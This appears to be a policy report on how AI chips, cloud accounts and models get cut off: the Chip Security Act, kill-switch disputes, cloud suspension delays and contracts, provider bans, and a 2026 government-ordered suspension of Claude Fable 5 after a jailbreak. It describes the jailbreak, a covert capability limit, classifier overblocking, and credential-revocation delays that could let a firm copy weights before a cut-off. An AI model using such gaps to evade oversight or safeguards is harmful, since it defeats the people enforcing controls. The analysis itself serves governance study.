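Supporters introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make checks of this kind compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of it for the annual defense bill. Under the text in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-center AI chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. It could choose among several kinds:

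- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the department considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips and has kept them under its control;
- timing-based location checks through a trusted landmark server;
- other methods that show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

The department could therefore comply without requiring any location software. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so the owner would have time to move or hide things. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but someone allegedly used a hair dryer to swap stickers just before an inspection, which suggests the worry is justified.

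The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the government's cost at $12 million through 2031, enough for ten extra employees at BIS. That seems a small staff for following up leads on hundreds of thousands of chips around the world, although the estimate mainly covers writing rules, licensing, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress.

Huizenga's text leaves stronger measures to later study. The department would assess ways to prevent tampering and "unauthorized use" within two years of enactment, then annually for three years. Each assessment would cover the measures' cost, their effect on performance and the new vulnerabilities they might create. The department could then take up to two years after an assessment to require whatever improvements it found appropriate. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, requirements based on the first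 assessment might not arrive until the end of 2030.

Under another clause, nothing in the text may be read as directing the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The text also does not direct it to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. This is weaker than a ban, because a future administration might argue that the later provision on improvements permits the department to require a kill switch. Opponents of kill switches who want certainty would need a clause with the words "may not require".

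The House passed its defense bill on July 22, according to MeriTalk. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the final package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. The leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include them. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. As of December 4, Congress had not released the final text, which may differ from Huizenga's.

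### The dispute over kill switches

The argument became international before any law had passed. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and days later it published its general case against them in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

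Nvidia's main technical objection is that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure that hackers or hostile governments could exploit. The company cites GPUs in CT scanners and air-traffic radar. Those examples are a little misleading because the Chip Security Act covers only chips for data centers, although hospitals depend on data centers too.

Petrie accepts that anyone who stole the private keys could issue unlimited licences, that anyone who destroyed every copy could disable the chips permanently, and that a flaw in the security blocks could stop legitimate work. Petrie proposes keeping several backups of the keys in different places, requiring several independent parties to sign each licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips. These measures would make a disaster less likely and limit its size, but they wouldn't remove the risk, which ordinary chips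 avoid because they have no such keys. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how often governments would need to switch chips off.

Nvidia cites the historical example of the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The government was to have access to copies of the keys so that it could read messages when it wished. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, and its existence damaged users' confidence. The comparison is only partly fair, because Clipper was meant to give the government access to private data, whereas a licence issuer needs only to receive a nonce and return a signature. Chips that use public-key licences also hold no secret to steal. Still, the chip must send around 10 kilobytes for each renewal, and Petrie acknowledges that operators of isolated data centers may suspect that other information could leave with it.

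Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the bill doesn't require what Nvidia is attacking. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that timing-based checks work without a backdoor or a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and would not reveal which models or data the chip was processing. The supporters seem to have the stronger argument on location checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls that Nvidia's representatives said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).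 Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment on Foster's account. Its decision in November to make tracking software compulsory for some customers weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible.

Nvidia also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Some farm machinery already has a similar control. In May 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken nearly $5 million worth of equipment from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it travelled more than 1,000 km to Chechnya, where the thieves found that the harvesters had been locked remotely and would not start. The lock may not have stopped them permanently, since CNN's source said they were looking for specialists in Russia who could get around it, and that they could have sold the machines for parts anyway.

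A Polish case is closer to a region lock. In 2023, the security research group Dragon Sector said it had found code in trains made by Newag that kept a train from running after it had spent time at a competitor's repair workshop. The code allegedly recognised the workshops by their GPS coordinates. The group got the trains running again. Newag denied responsibility. If the group's account is right, the operators had bought trains with an undisclosed location lock that served the seller's commercial interests.

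Cases like these help explain why lost trust is the hardest of Nvidia's objections to answer. Even if the licence were advertised openly rather than hidden, a foreign buyer would have to trust the issuer to use it only for the stated reasons, under current and future governments. To address this concern, the FlexHEG proposal would require all or most of a group of governments to approve certain operations, so that no single country could switch off another's chips. Ansari notes that nobody has yet designed such an arrangement in detail. It would also make the switch slower to use. If China were in the group and every member had to agree before chips could be disabled, the United States could not use the switch to enforce export controls against China.

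## How does a cloud provider cut off a customer?

A cloud provider doesn't need special chips to stop a customer's work. It can use its control plane, the management software that creates, limits and stops customers' machines and credentials. If the provider decided to suspend the hypothetical firm that rents 1,000 accelerators, it would go roughly in this order:

1. Block new machines, for example by cutting the firm's quota to zero, so that the firm can't start more jobs.
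2. Revoke credentials. These include passwords and API keys, the codes that programs send to identify themselves.
3. End existing sessions or wait for them to expire. Someone who has already logged in holds an access token, a temporary pass that can outlive the password behind it.
4. Stop running jobs. A training run doesn't need anyone to be logged in, so it could continue for weeks after the firm lost its passwords.
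5. Freeze the stored data, and later return or delete it.

When Google Cloud suspends a project (the unit in which customers group their machines and data), it shuts down the running work, locks users out and emails the owners instructions for an appeal, according to its *Project suspension guidelines*. Google has promised to answer appeals within two business days. After nine months of suspension, it marks the project for deletion. It deletes some stored files soon after that and everything else after about 30 days.

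A cut-off can be narrow or broad, depending on what the provider suspends. If Google suspends a billing account, everything attached to it stops, including projects with no violations. Customers may have to restart some services by hand after they get the account back.

### Why "at once" can mean an hour

A large cloud service keeps copies of its access rules on many servers, so a change takes time to reach them all. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a change to an access policy typically takes two minutes, but can take seven minutes or longer. Many customers give access to a group rather than to each person. Google Cloud warns that changes to a group's membership can take hours, and removing someone is generally slower than adding them.

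Deleted API keys can also keep working for a while. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* describes a test in which researchers deleted a key and kept sending three to five requests a second. Over ten trials, the keys worked for a median of about 16 minutes after deletion, although Google told users on the deletion screen that the key could no longer make requests.

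Access tokens cause a different delay. A service can check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer to confirm that the account still exists. This is fast, but the service may accept a token from a closed account. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* guide for Azure DevOps, a service for software developers, tokens generally last an hour, so the service could take that long to detect a deleted account. Microsoft's remedy is to let the issuer notify a service that it should stop accepting a token. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes.

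These delays make little difference to a 100-day training project. They matter more if the firm expects the suspension, because 16 minutes may be enough to copy a trained model's weights to another company's servers. A careful provider would therefore freeze storage and outside network connections before revoking the firm's credentials.

### What the contracts allow

The large providers' standard contracts let them suspend customers quickly. The June 2026 customer agreement of Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), lets it suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" for a material breach, late payment, insolvency, possible fraud or a security risk. It can also do so if the customer's activity "could subject us, our affiliates, or any third party to liability", which would cover a great deal. AWS can end the whole contract immediately "to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities".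 Because this clause includes "requests", a government may not need a court order.

Under its October 2025 terms, Google Cloud seems able to suspend a customer immediately for any breach of its acceptable-use policy, which sets out forbidden uses (Google Cloud, 2025). One clause has Google ask the customer to fix the problem and wait 24 hours before suspending. But another allows immediate suspension for breaking any of a list of restrictions, which includes using the service in violation of the policy. The list also includes breaches of export control law, and Google can suspend immediately if it reasonably believes that the law requires it.

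Google widened its powers to cut off customers in September 2026. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, Google can now suspend a customer who hasn't missed a payment if it "reasonably determines that Customer poses a risk of non-payment". This applies only to customers who use slow payment methods, such as bank transfers. Google can also terminate a contract immediately over a breach that it considers impossible to fix. Previously, a customer in material breach generally had 30 days to fix it, although Google Cloud could already terminate immediately over export control violations.

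Microsoft commits to more restraint in its 2019 Online Subscription Agreement, promising to suspend only "the minimum necessary part" of a service, and only for as long as the problem lasts. But *For Online Services*, part of Microsoft's product terms, also lets it end a service in an entire country if local regulation makes the service too hard to run there.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
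|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of usage rules | Suspension immediately upon notice | Suspension after 24 hours, or immediately under another clause | Suspension after notice, or immediately if urgent |
| Late payment | Suspension immediately upon notice | Suspension, with no set notice period | Suspension after 30 days' notice |
| Stored data | 30 days to retrieve it after some terminations | Deletion about ten months after suspension | Possible deletion if the customer hasn't fixed the problem within 60 days |

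AWS must give 30 days' notice before it drops a customer without giving a reason. Customers dropped this way, and those who leave voluntarily, then have another 30 days to retrieve their data if they have paid their bills. Customers whose contracts AWS ends for cause, or to satisfy a government, have no such right, so AWS has the least duty to return data to the customers a regulator would most want to cut off.

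These are standard terms, and a firm that rents 1,000 accelerators may well have negotiated its own. Any separately signed agreement overrides Google's terms. Such agreements are rarely public, but a customer spending that much could probably get longer notice.

### From virtual machines to someone else's building

A provider has the most control when it rents out virtual machines, which are shares of a physical server that each behave like a separate computer. The provider runs a program called a hypervisor underneath them, so it can stop one customer's machine while others on the same server keep running.

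With a bare-metal server, the customer gets the whole physical machine and installs its own operating system, with no hypervisor underneath. The provider can still disconnect the server from the network or turn it off through a management controller, a small separate computer on the server's circuit board. But the provider can see less of what the server is doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a provider without privileged access to a server could still estimate the amount of computing from power consumption and network traffic.

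If a customer leases a whole cluster for several years, it will probably manage its own user accounts and job scheduling, so the provider may not know which users are running what. The provider can switch off the cluster or some of its servers, but it would struggle to pick out one forbidden project. If the customer has sublet part of the cluster to other companies, they may lose access too.

Long leases also make an operator less willing to act. Tan describes Chinese customers in Southeast Asia reserving chips for five to seven years. A typical chip design stays in frontier training for 3.9 years, so these leases can give the tenant nearly everything an owner would get from the chips. The operator can still cut the power, but it would give up years of income. Tan also mentions a $1.2 billion deal by the Chinese company Tencent in December 2025 for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips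 at a Japanese cloud provider, or $80,000 per chip. An operator with such a contract would probably want a legal order, or at least very strong evidence, before turning anything off.

A provider has the least control in colocation, where the firm owns the accelerators and rents only space, power and cooling in someone else's building. The building's operator has no credentials for the machines. It can cut the power, unplug the network or lock the firm's staff out, all of which would be highly disruptive. But unless a court or government intervened, the firm could truck its servers (125 of them, at eight accelerators each) to another site, and the cut-off would last only as long as the move. Tan cites a forecast that colocation in Southeast Asia will grow 42% faster than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years, so the arrangement may become more common there.

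### Who holds the switch in a chain

Several companies can stand between a chip and its user. Suppose an investor owns the 1,000 accelerators, an operator runs them in its data center, and a reseller rents time on them to the firm. The reseller can close the firm's account. The operator can close the reseller's account or turn off the machines. The investor has a legal claim to the chips but can't turn them off unless it also holds administrator credentials. Without those, it would have to persuade the operator or go to court.

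When a firm rents computing through a reseller, the reseller probably knows who the firm is, but the operator of the machines may know only the reseller. If the operator learns that someone is misusing its machines, it may have to choose between cutting off all the reseller's customers and asking the reseller to act, which takes time and may alert the firm. A government has the same problem and is one step further from the firm, although it can remove a step by putting licence duties directly on the operator.

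A Google Cloud reseller can suspend a customer through Google's control plane, and the customer must then work with the reseller to lift the suspension, according to Google Cloud's guide for resellers. Google itself intervenes only in rare cases. Google won't give a reseller access to the customer's project, even if the reseller manages the billing, so the reseller can stop work that it can't inspect.

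Law Insider's *AWS Services Interruption Sample Clauses* includes a contract term that lets AWS immediately suspend the reseller accounts that a customer uses. AWS notifies the reseller, which alone is responsible for telling the customer, so the customer might first learn of the suspension when its computing jobs stop.

### Three cut-offs

In three well-known cases, the decision to cut off a customer took much longer than the technical steps would have required.

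Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, ran on AWS. In mid-November 2020, AWS began sending Parler examples of posts that encouraged violence. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS announced that it would suspend Parler's account at the end of the following day. The site went offline early on January 11, less than two days after the announcement and about eight weeks after the first complaints. The suspension covered the entire service, though AWS promised to preserve Parler's data and help move it. Parler sued, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. On January 21, a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service. Parler returned on February 15 with a different host.

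Microsoft acted faster against Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union put Nayara under sanctions on July 18, 2025, and Microsoft suspended its services four days later. Employees lost access to their Outlook email and Teams accounts and the data in them, but the refinery kept running. Nayara went to court in Delhi, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft had restored the services by July 30. Nayara was using office software rather than rented accelerators, but Microsoft has much the same power over both kinds of account.

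The cut-off took longer in the Israeli case. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud in the Netherlands. Microsoft commissioned an outside review. Fifty days after the report, on September 25, it announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. It gave no date for restoring them, and the ministry kept other Microsoft services, including cybersecurity. The cut-off may have achieved little. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article.

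Suppose the firm had started a forbidden 100-day project on the day someone accused it. Cutting off its access in four days, as fast as Microsoft responded to the Nayara sanctions, would have prevented 96% of the intended use, while taking 50 days would have prevented half.

Evidence probably explains much of the difference. The EU had published Nayara's name on a sanctions list, so Microsoft had little to investigate. The allegation about Unit 8200 concerned what a customer was doing with its storage, and Microsoft had said in May 2025 that earlier reviews found no evidence that Israel's military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The later review relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, and did not look at the customer's stored content. Those records supported parts of the Guardian's report.

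### Cloud providers as enforcers

Heim and colleagues propose that governments systematically use cloud providers' power to cut customers off. Providers would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and act as "enforcers" against those who break the rules. For example, a provider could refuse to supply enough computing power for a very large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. If a job looked suspicious, the provider could slow or stop it during an investigation without closing the customer's whole account, so a mistake would do less harm.

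Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as "highly feasible" because providers already do it routinely. They consider it currently impossible to cut off a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. If a model on the firm's machines began to spread like a computer worm, the provider could stop all 1,000 accelerators once it found out. It would have much more trouble finding copies of the model in other customers' accounts.

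A provider can act only on what it has detected or been told. Heim and colleagues expect that providers can recognise large-scale training but cannot tell which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a required safety test. Contracts also limit what a provider may look at. AWS promises not to access or use customers' content except to provide or maintain its services or comply with the law. Google has more freedom to look. It reserves the right to review customers' applications and data when it investigates a possible breach of its usage policy, though it still needs some reason to start an investigation.

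One possible way around this is confidential computing, which uses protected areas inside a chip to hide a customer's code and data even from the provider. Heim and colleagues hope that customers could use it to prove particular facts, such as which data they trained on, without revealing anything else. When they wrote, nobody had fully tested such proofs in commercial use. Confidential computing would also make it harder for a provider to inspect a suspicious job, so it would help with enforcement only if customers had to supply the proofs.

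Customers can also spread a job over several providers. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring", in which criminals split a large bank transaction into smaller ones to avoid automatic reports. A developer could train a model for one month with each of three providers and stay below the reporting threshold at all of them. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers measure how fast a customer is computing as well as how much computing it has done in total. A provider would then notice a customer whose rate would exceed the threshold over a full training run, even if the customer left after a month.

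Enforcement is even harder when the cloud provider is also the developer. Google trains its models in its own data centers, so employees enforcing the rules would have to cut off their own company's project. Heim and colleagues want the rules for customers to apply to internal use too, but a regulator could hardly rely on a company to report and punish itself.

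## How does a model provider ban a user or withdraw a model?

A model provider can end a customer's access by refusing their next request. Each request includes an API key and the name of a model, and the provider's software can check both before the model answers. Because customers send one request at a time, a model provider usually has less to stop than a cloud provider, which has to find and stop a suspended customer's running jobs.

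It can also choose how much to withdraw. These actions run roughly from narrow to broad:

| Action | What the provider needs to know | Whom it can hit by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | What the request asks for | People whose harmless requests look dangerous |
| Limit a feature | Which kinds of use are risky | Everyone who uses the feature legitimately |
| Revoke a key | Which key the misuse came through | Other people and programs that share the key |
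| Ban an organisation | Who is behind an account | Employees and customers who did nothing wrong |
| Block a country | Where requests come from | Harmless users there, and outsiders whose traffic passes through |
| Block an ownership group | Who owns each customer, through any number of intermediate companies | Subsidiaries with ordinary business |
| Retire a model | Nothing about its users | Every legitimate user |

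Withdrawing a model from everyone is easiest, because the provider doesn't need to know who uses it. Cutting off only some users requires better information, and some of it, such as who owns a company, doesn't appear in any request. A provider with only a few hours to act may therefore have to cut off far more people than it wants to.

### Refusals, limits and bans

Providers refuse individual requests using classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers used by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the user gets a notice and a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still doesn't reach anything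 dangerous. As a result, they also block some legitimate questions from programmers and security staff.

According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Fable 5 also launched with a limit that degraded its answers about how to build powerful AI models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company walked back the limit a day after the launch, after AI researchers and developers had accused it of "secret sabotage". When a covert limit affects the wrong person, the mistake is hard to correct because that person can't easily tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one.

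Revoking an API key is more precise if the provider and the customer both know what the key is used for. In 2024, OpenAI warned a developer about requests from countries where it doesn't offer its services. The Decoder reported that the developer had several keys for different projects and couldn't tell which one was responsible. OpenAI's support staff eventually said that the requests came from China or Hong Kong. The cause was apparently a program on the network of Cloudflare, an internet services company. The program produced about 5% of the developer's traffic, so revoking all the keys would have stopped about 19 legitimate requests for every suspect one.

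Banning an organisation works best when the provider already knows its customers. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic offered an earlier model, Mythos, only to organisations it had selected. The US government suspected one of them, a global telecommunications company, of having ties to China and asked Anthropic to cut it off. Anthropic did so quickly, according to a source close to it cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Some news reports identified the company as South Korea's SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. Because Anthropic knew its customers, it could be sure that it had cut off the right company, but this didn't settle whether the suspicion was correct.

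Most bans concern much smaller customers. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. In November 2025, Anthropic described a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

Providers also cut customers off for commercial reasons. According to Varun Mohan, chief executive of the coding-tool company Windsurf, Anthropic cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for several Claude models in June 2025, with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's cofounder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf could still get some Claude capacity through other companies, but not enough to replace what it lost.

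### Blocking countries and owners

In June 2024, OpenAI told developers in China by memo that it would soon block their access. A spokeswoman told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that the company was taking "additional steps to block API traffic" from unsupported regions. The block, which also applied to Russia, Iran, North Korea and several other countries, was due to start on July 9, about two weeks after the news broke. OpenAI had never officially served any of these countries, but *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* notes that it appeared to have been answering API calls from them anyway and had enforced its limits lightly. Developers who had built products on its models were therefore losing working access, even though OpenAI was formally only enforcing an existing restriction. Chinese competitors immediately invited them to switch.

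A country block relies on internet addresses, which show roughly where a request comes from, so it misses a Chinese company that sends its requests through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic tried to close this gap in September 2025 with an ownership rule. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), the rule bars any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, wherever the organisation operates. Anthropic justified the rule in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) by saying that governments such as China's can legally compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

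To apply such a rule, Anthropic has to find out who owns a customer, and perhaps who owns the owner. The threshold also produces odd results. A majority Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore with no military ties loses access, while the rule as reported does not cover a defense supplier with a 49% Chinese shareholder.

### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing security holes in important software. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit such holes better than all but the most skilled experts.

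Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the fullest account of the next day, cites an Anthropic source who said the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The source said the caller gave no details beyond a "national security threat". Anthropic left the models running while it argued with the government.

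At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In it, Lutnick required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed.

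The order applied inside the United States because a rule on "deemed exports" treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a foreign person here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's own engineers.

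Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension at 8:50 pm. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) records when it took effect. Willison, a programmer, had a script that sent "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. The script got a greeting back just before 9:58 pm and, at 9:59, an error message recommending Opus 4.8. Willison lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter, or about nine hours after the phone call. Much of that time probably went into legal advice and last-minute talks. Microsoft's suspension of Nayara Energy had taken four days.

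### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans in the United States, whom the order allowed it to serve. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Anthropic could have used IP addresses to block requests from abroad. But neither a Chicago IP address nor payment details show whether a user is an American, a French engineer on a work visa, or a permanent resident from India, whom the order didn't cover. The problem is worse for business customers, because Anthropic may know which company holds an API key but not which employee is behind a request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many requests come from internal tools and autonomous agents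 rather than people logging in. Complying person by person would have required each customer to know the nationality of everyone whose work passed through those systems.

The order was much broader than its stated purpose. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. But Commerce restricted every foreign person, including citizens of allied countries, and Anthropic then had to cut off Americans too. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people lost access to a commercial model, although it was already blocking users inside China.

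Anthropic might have been able to check the passports of some American customers in the weeks that followed. Checking a large share of its users would have meant collecting huge numbers of identity documents to comply with an order that both sides said they hoped to end soon.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

On June 13, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version of events, which is summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a trusted partner had broken through the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it "reluctantly" imposed controls only after Amodei refused. Sacks thought it hard to deny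 that a bypass was serious if it let someone operate a cyberweapon.

Officials also distrusted Anthropic's judgment about who should have Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including the telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. But an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in the talks about the jailbreak.

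Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known. Anthropic suspected that no provider could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that treating one narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would therefore "essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

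Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found them. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

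Anthropic has the better case on this jailbreak. If weaker models could do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers, and the government has not published technical evidence to the contrary. After learning of one bypass, officials could reasonably worry about the next, since Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. But that worry would also apply to other companies' models, and an administration official told Axios that the government did not consider those a national security threat because they fell short of Mythos.

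Lawyers also questioned whether Commerce had the power to issue the order. Users of an API never receive the model, and BIS had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

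### The return

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American companies and government agencies. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in the month. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed offline.

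The new letter also exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and of every listed organisation, so Anthropic only had to check which organisation a request came from, not the nationality of the person who sent it. That was possible for a product with a few hundred known customers, but it would not have worked for Fable 5, which anyone could buy.

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, at the government's request. This denied the public access to a new model rather than withdrawing one it already had. It probably caused much less disruption, because nobody had yet built anything on GPT-5.6.

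Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Lutnick kept the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also publicly promised to give the government earlier pre-release access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for testing.

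The government began with the broadest action available but ended up accepting one of the narrowest in place of the suspension. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Building and negotiating this fix took over two weeks. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, and some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

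Under the formula for the share of intended use denied, a customer who had planned to use Fable 5 for 100 days from its launch would have lost at least 96% of that use if the withdrawal had been permanent. The model came back after about 19 days, so the customer lost about 19%.

### Models sold through another company's cloud

Anthropic also sells its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. At 9:26 pm on June 12, AWS told customers of Bedrock, its service for AI models, that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "for all users in all regions". Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves the notice, whose wording suggests that AWS controlled access through Bedrock and that Anthropic could only ask AWS to revoke it. Lutnick had written to Anthropic, so the government was relying on Anthropic to get AWS to act.

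AWS had good reason to cooperate because its parent company had reported the jailbreak. A cloud company less sympathetic to the order could have waited for legal advice or for its own letter from Commerce. Commerce could presumably have sent one, but each extra step would have delayed the cut-off.

Other sales work differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for a later model, lists "Anthropic managed" and "Google managed" versions on Google Cloud and an "Anthropic hosted" version on Microsoft's service. If the labels mean what they seem to, Anthropic can switch off the versions it runs itself, but Google would have to switch off the one it manages.

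When a provider sells its model through a cloud company, banning one customer is harder than withdrawing the model. Withdrawing a model requires only the model's name, which every seller knows. To ban a Bedrock customer, Anthropic may need AWS to identify the customer, just as a data center operator may need its reseller to identify one. AWS can suspend the customer's whole cloud account without asking Anthropic, but this would also stop websites and databases unrelated to AI.

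Many people also use models through other companies' products. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, disabled Fable 5 at 11:04 pm on June 12, about an hour after Willison's requests began to fail, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). Netlify, a web hosting company that passes customers' requests on to AI models, posted a notice early the next morning that requests to Fable 5 were failing (Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026)). Neither company had to do anything for the withdrawal to work, because their requests went to a model that was no longer available.

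Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on July 1, and Notion closed its incident at 6:08 that evening. Customers of the three big clouds regained access a little later.

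## What does a cut-off user keep, and how does it regain access?

A user who loses access to a service can keep using anything it has already copied to machines that the supplier can't reach. When Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, for example, customers kept the code it had written for them. A user who has been cut off may also find another way to get access.

### What the user takes away

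The hypothetical firm that rents 1,000 accelerators to train a model could keep its processed training data, the finished weights and any checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, normally with the other numbers needed to resume. Developers save checkpoints often so that a hardware failure doesn't ruin the run, and these checkpoints also protect them against a cut-off.

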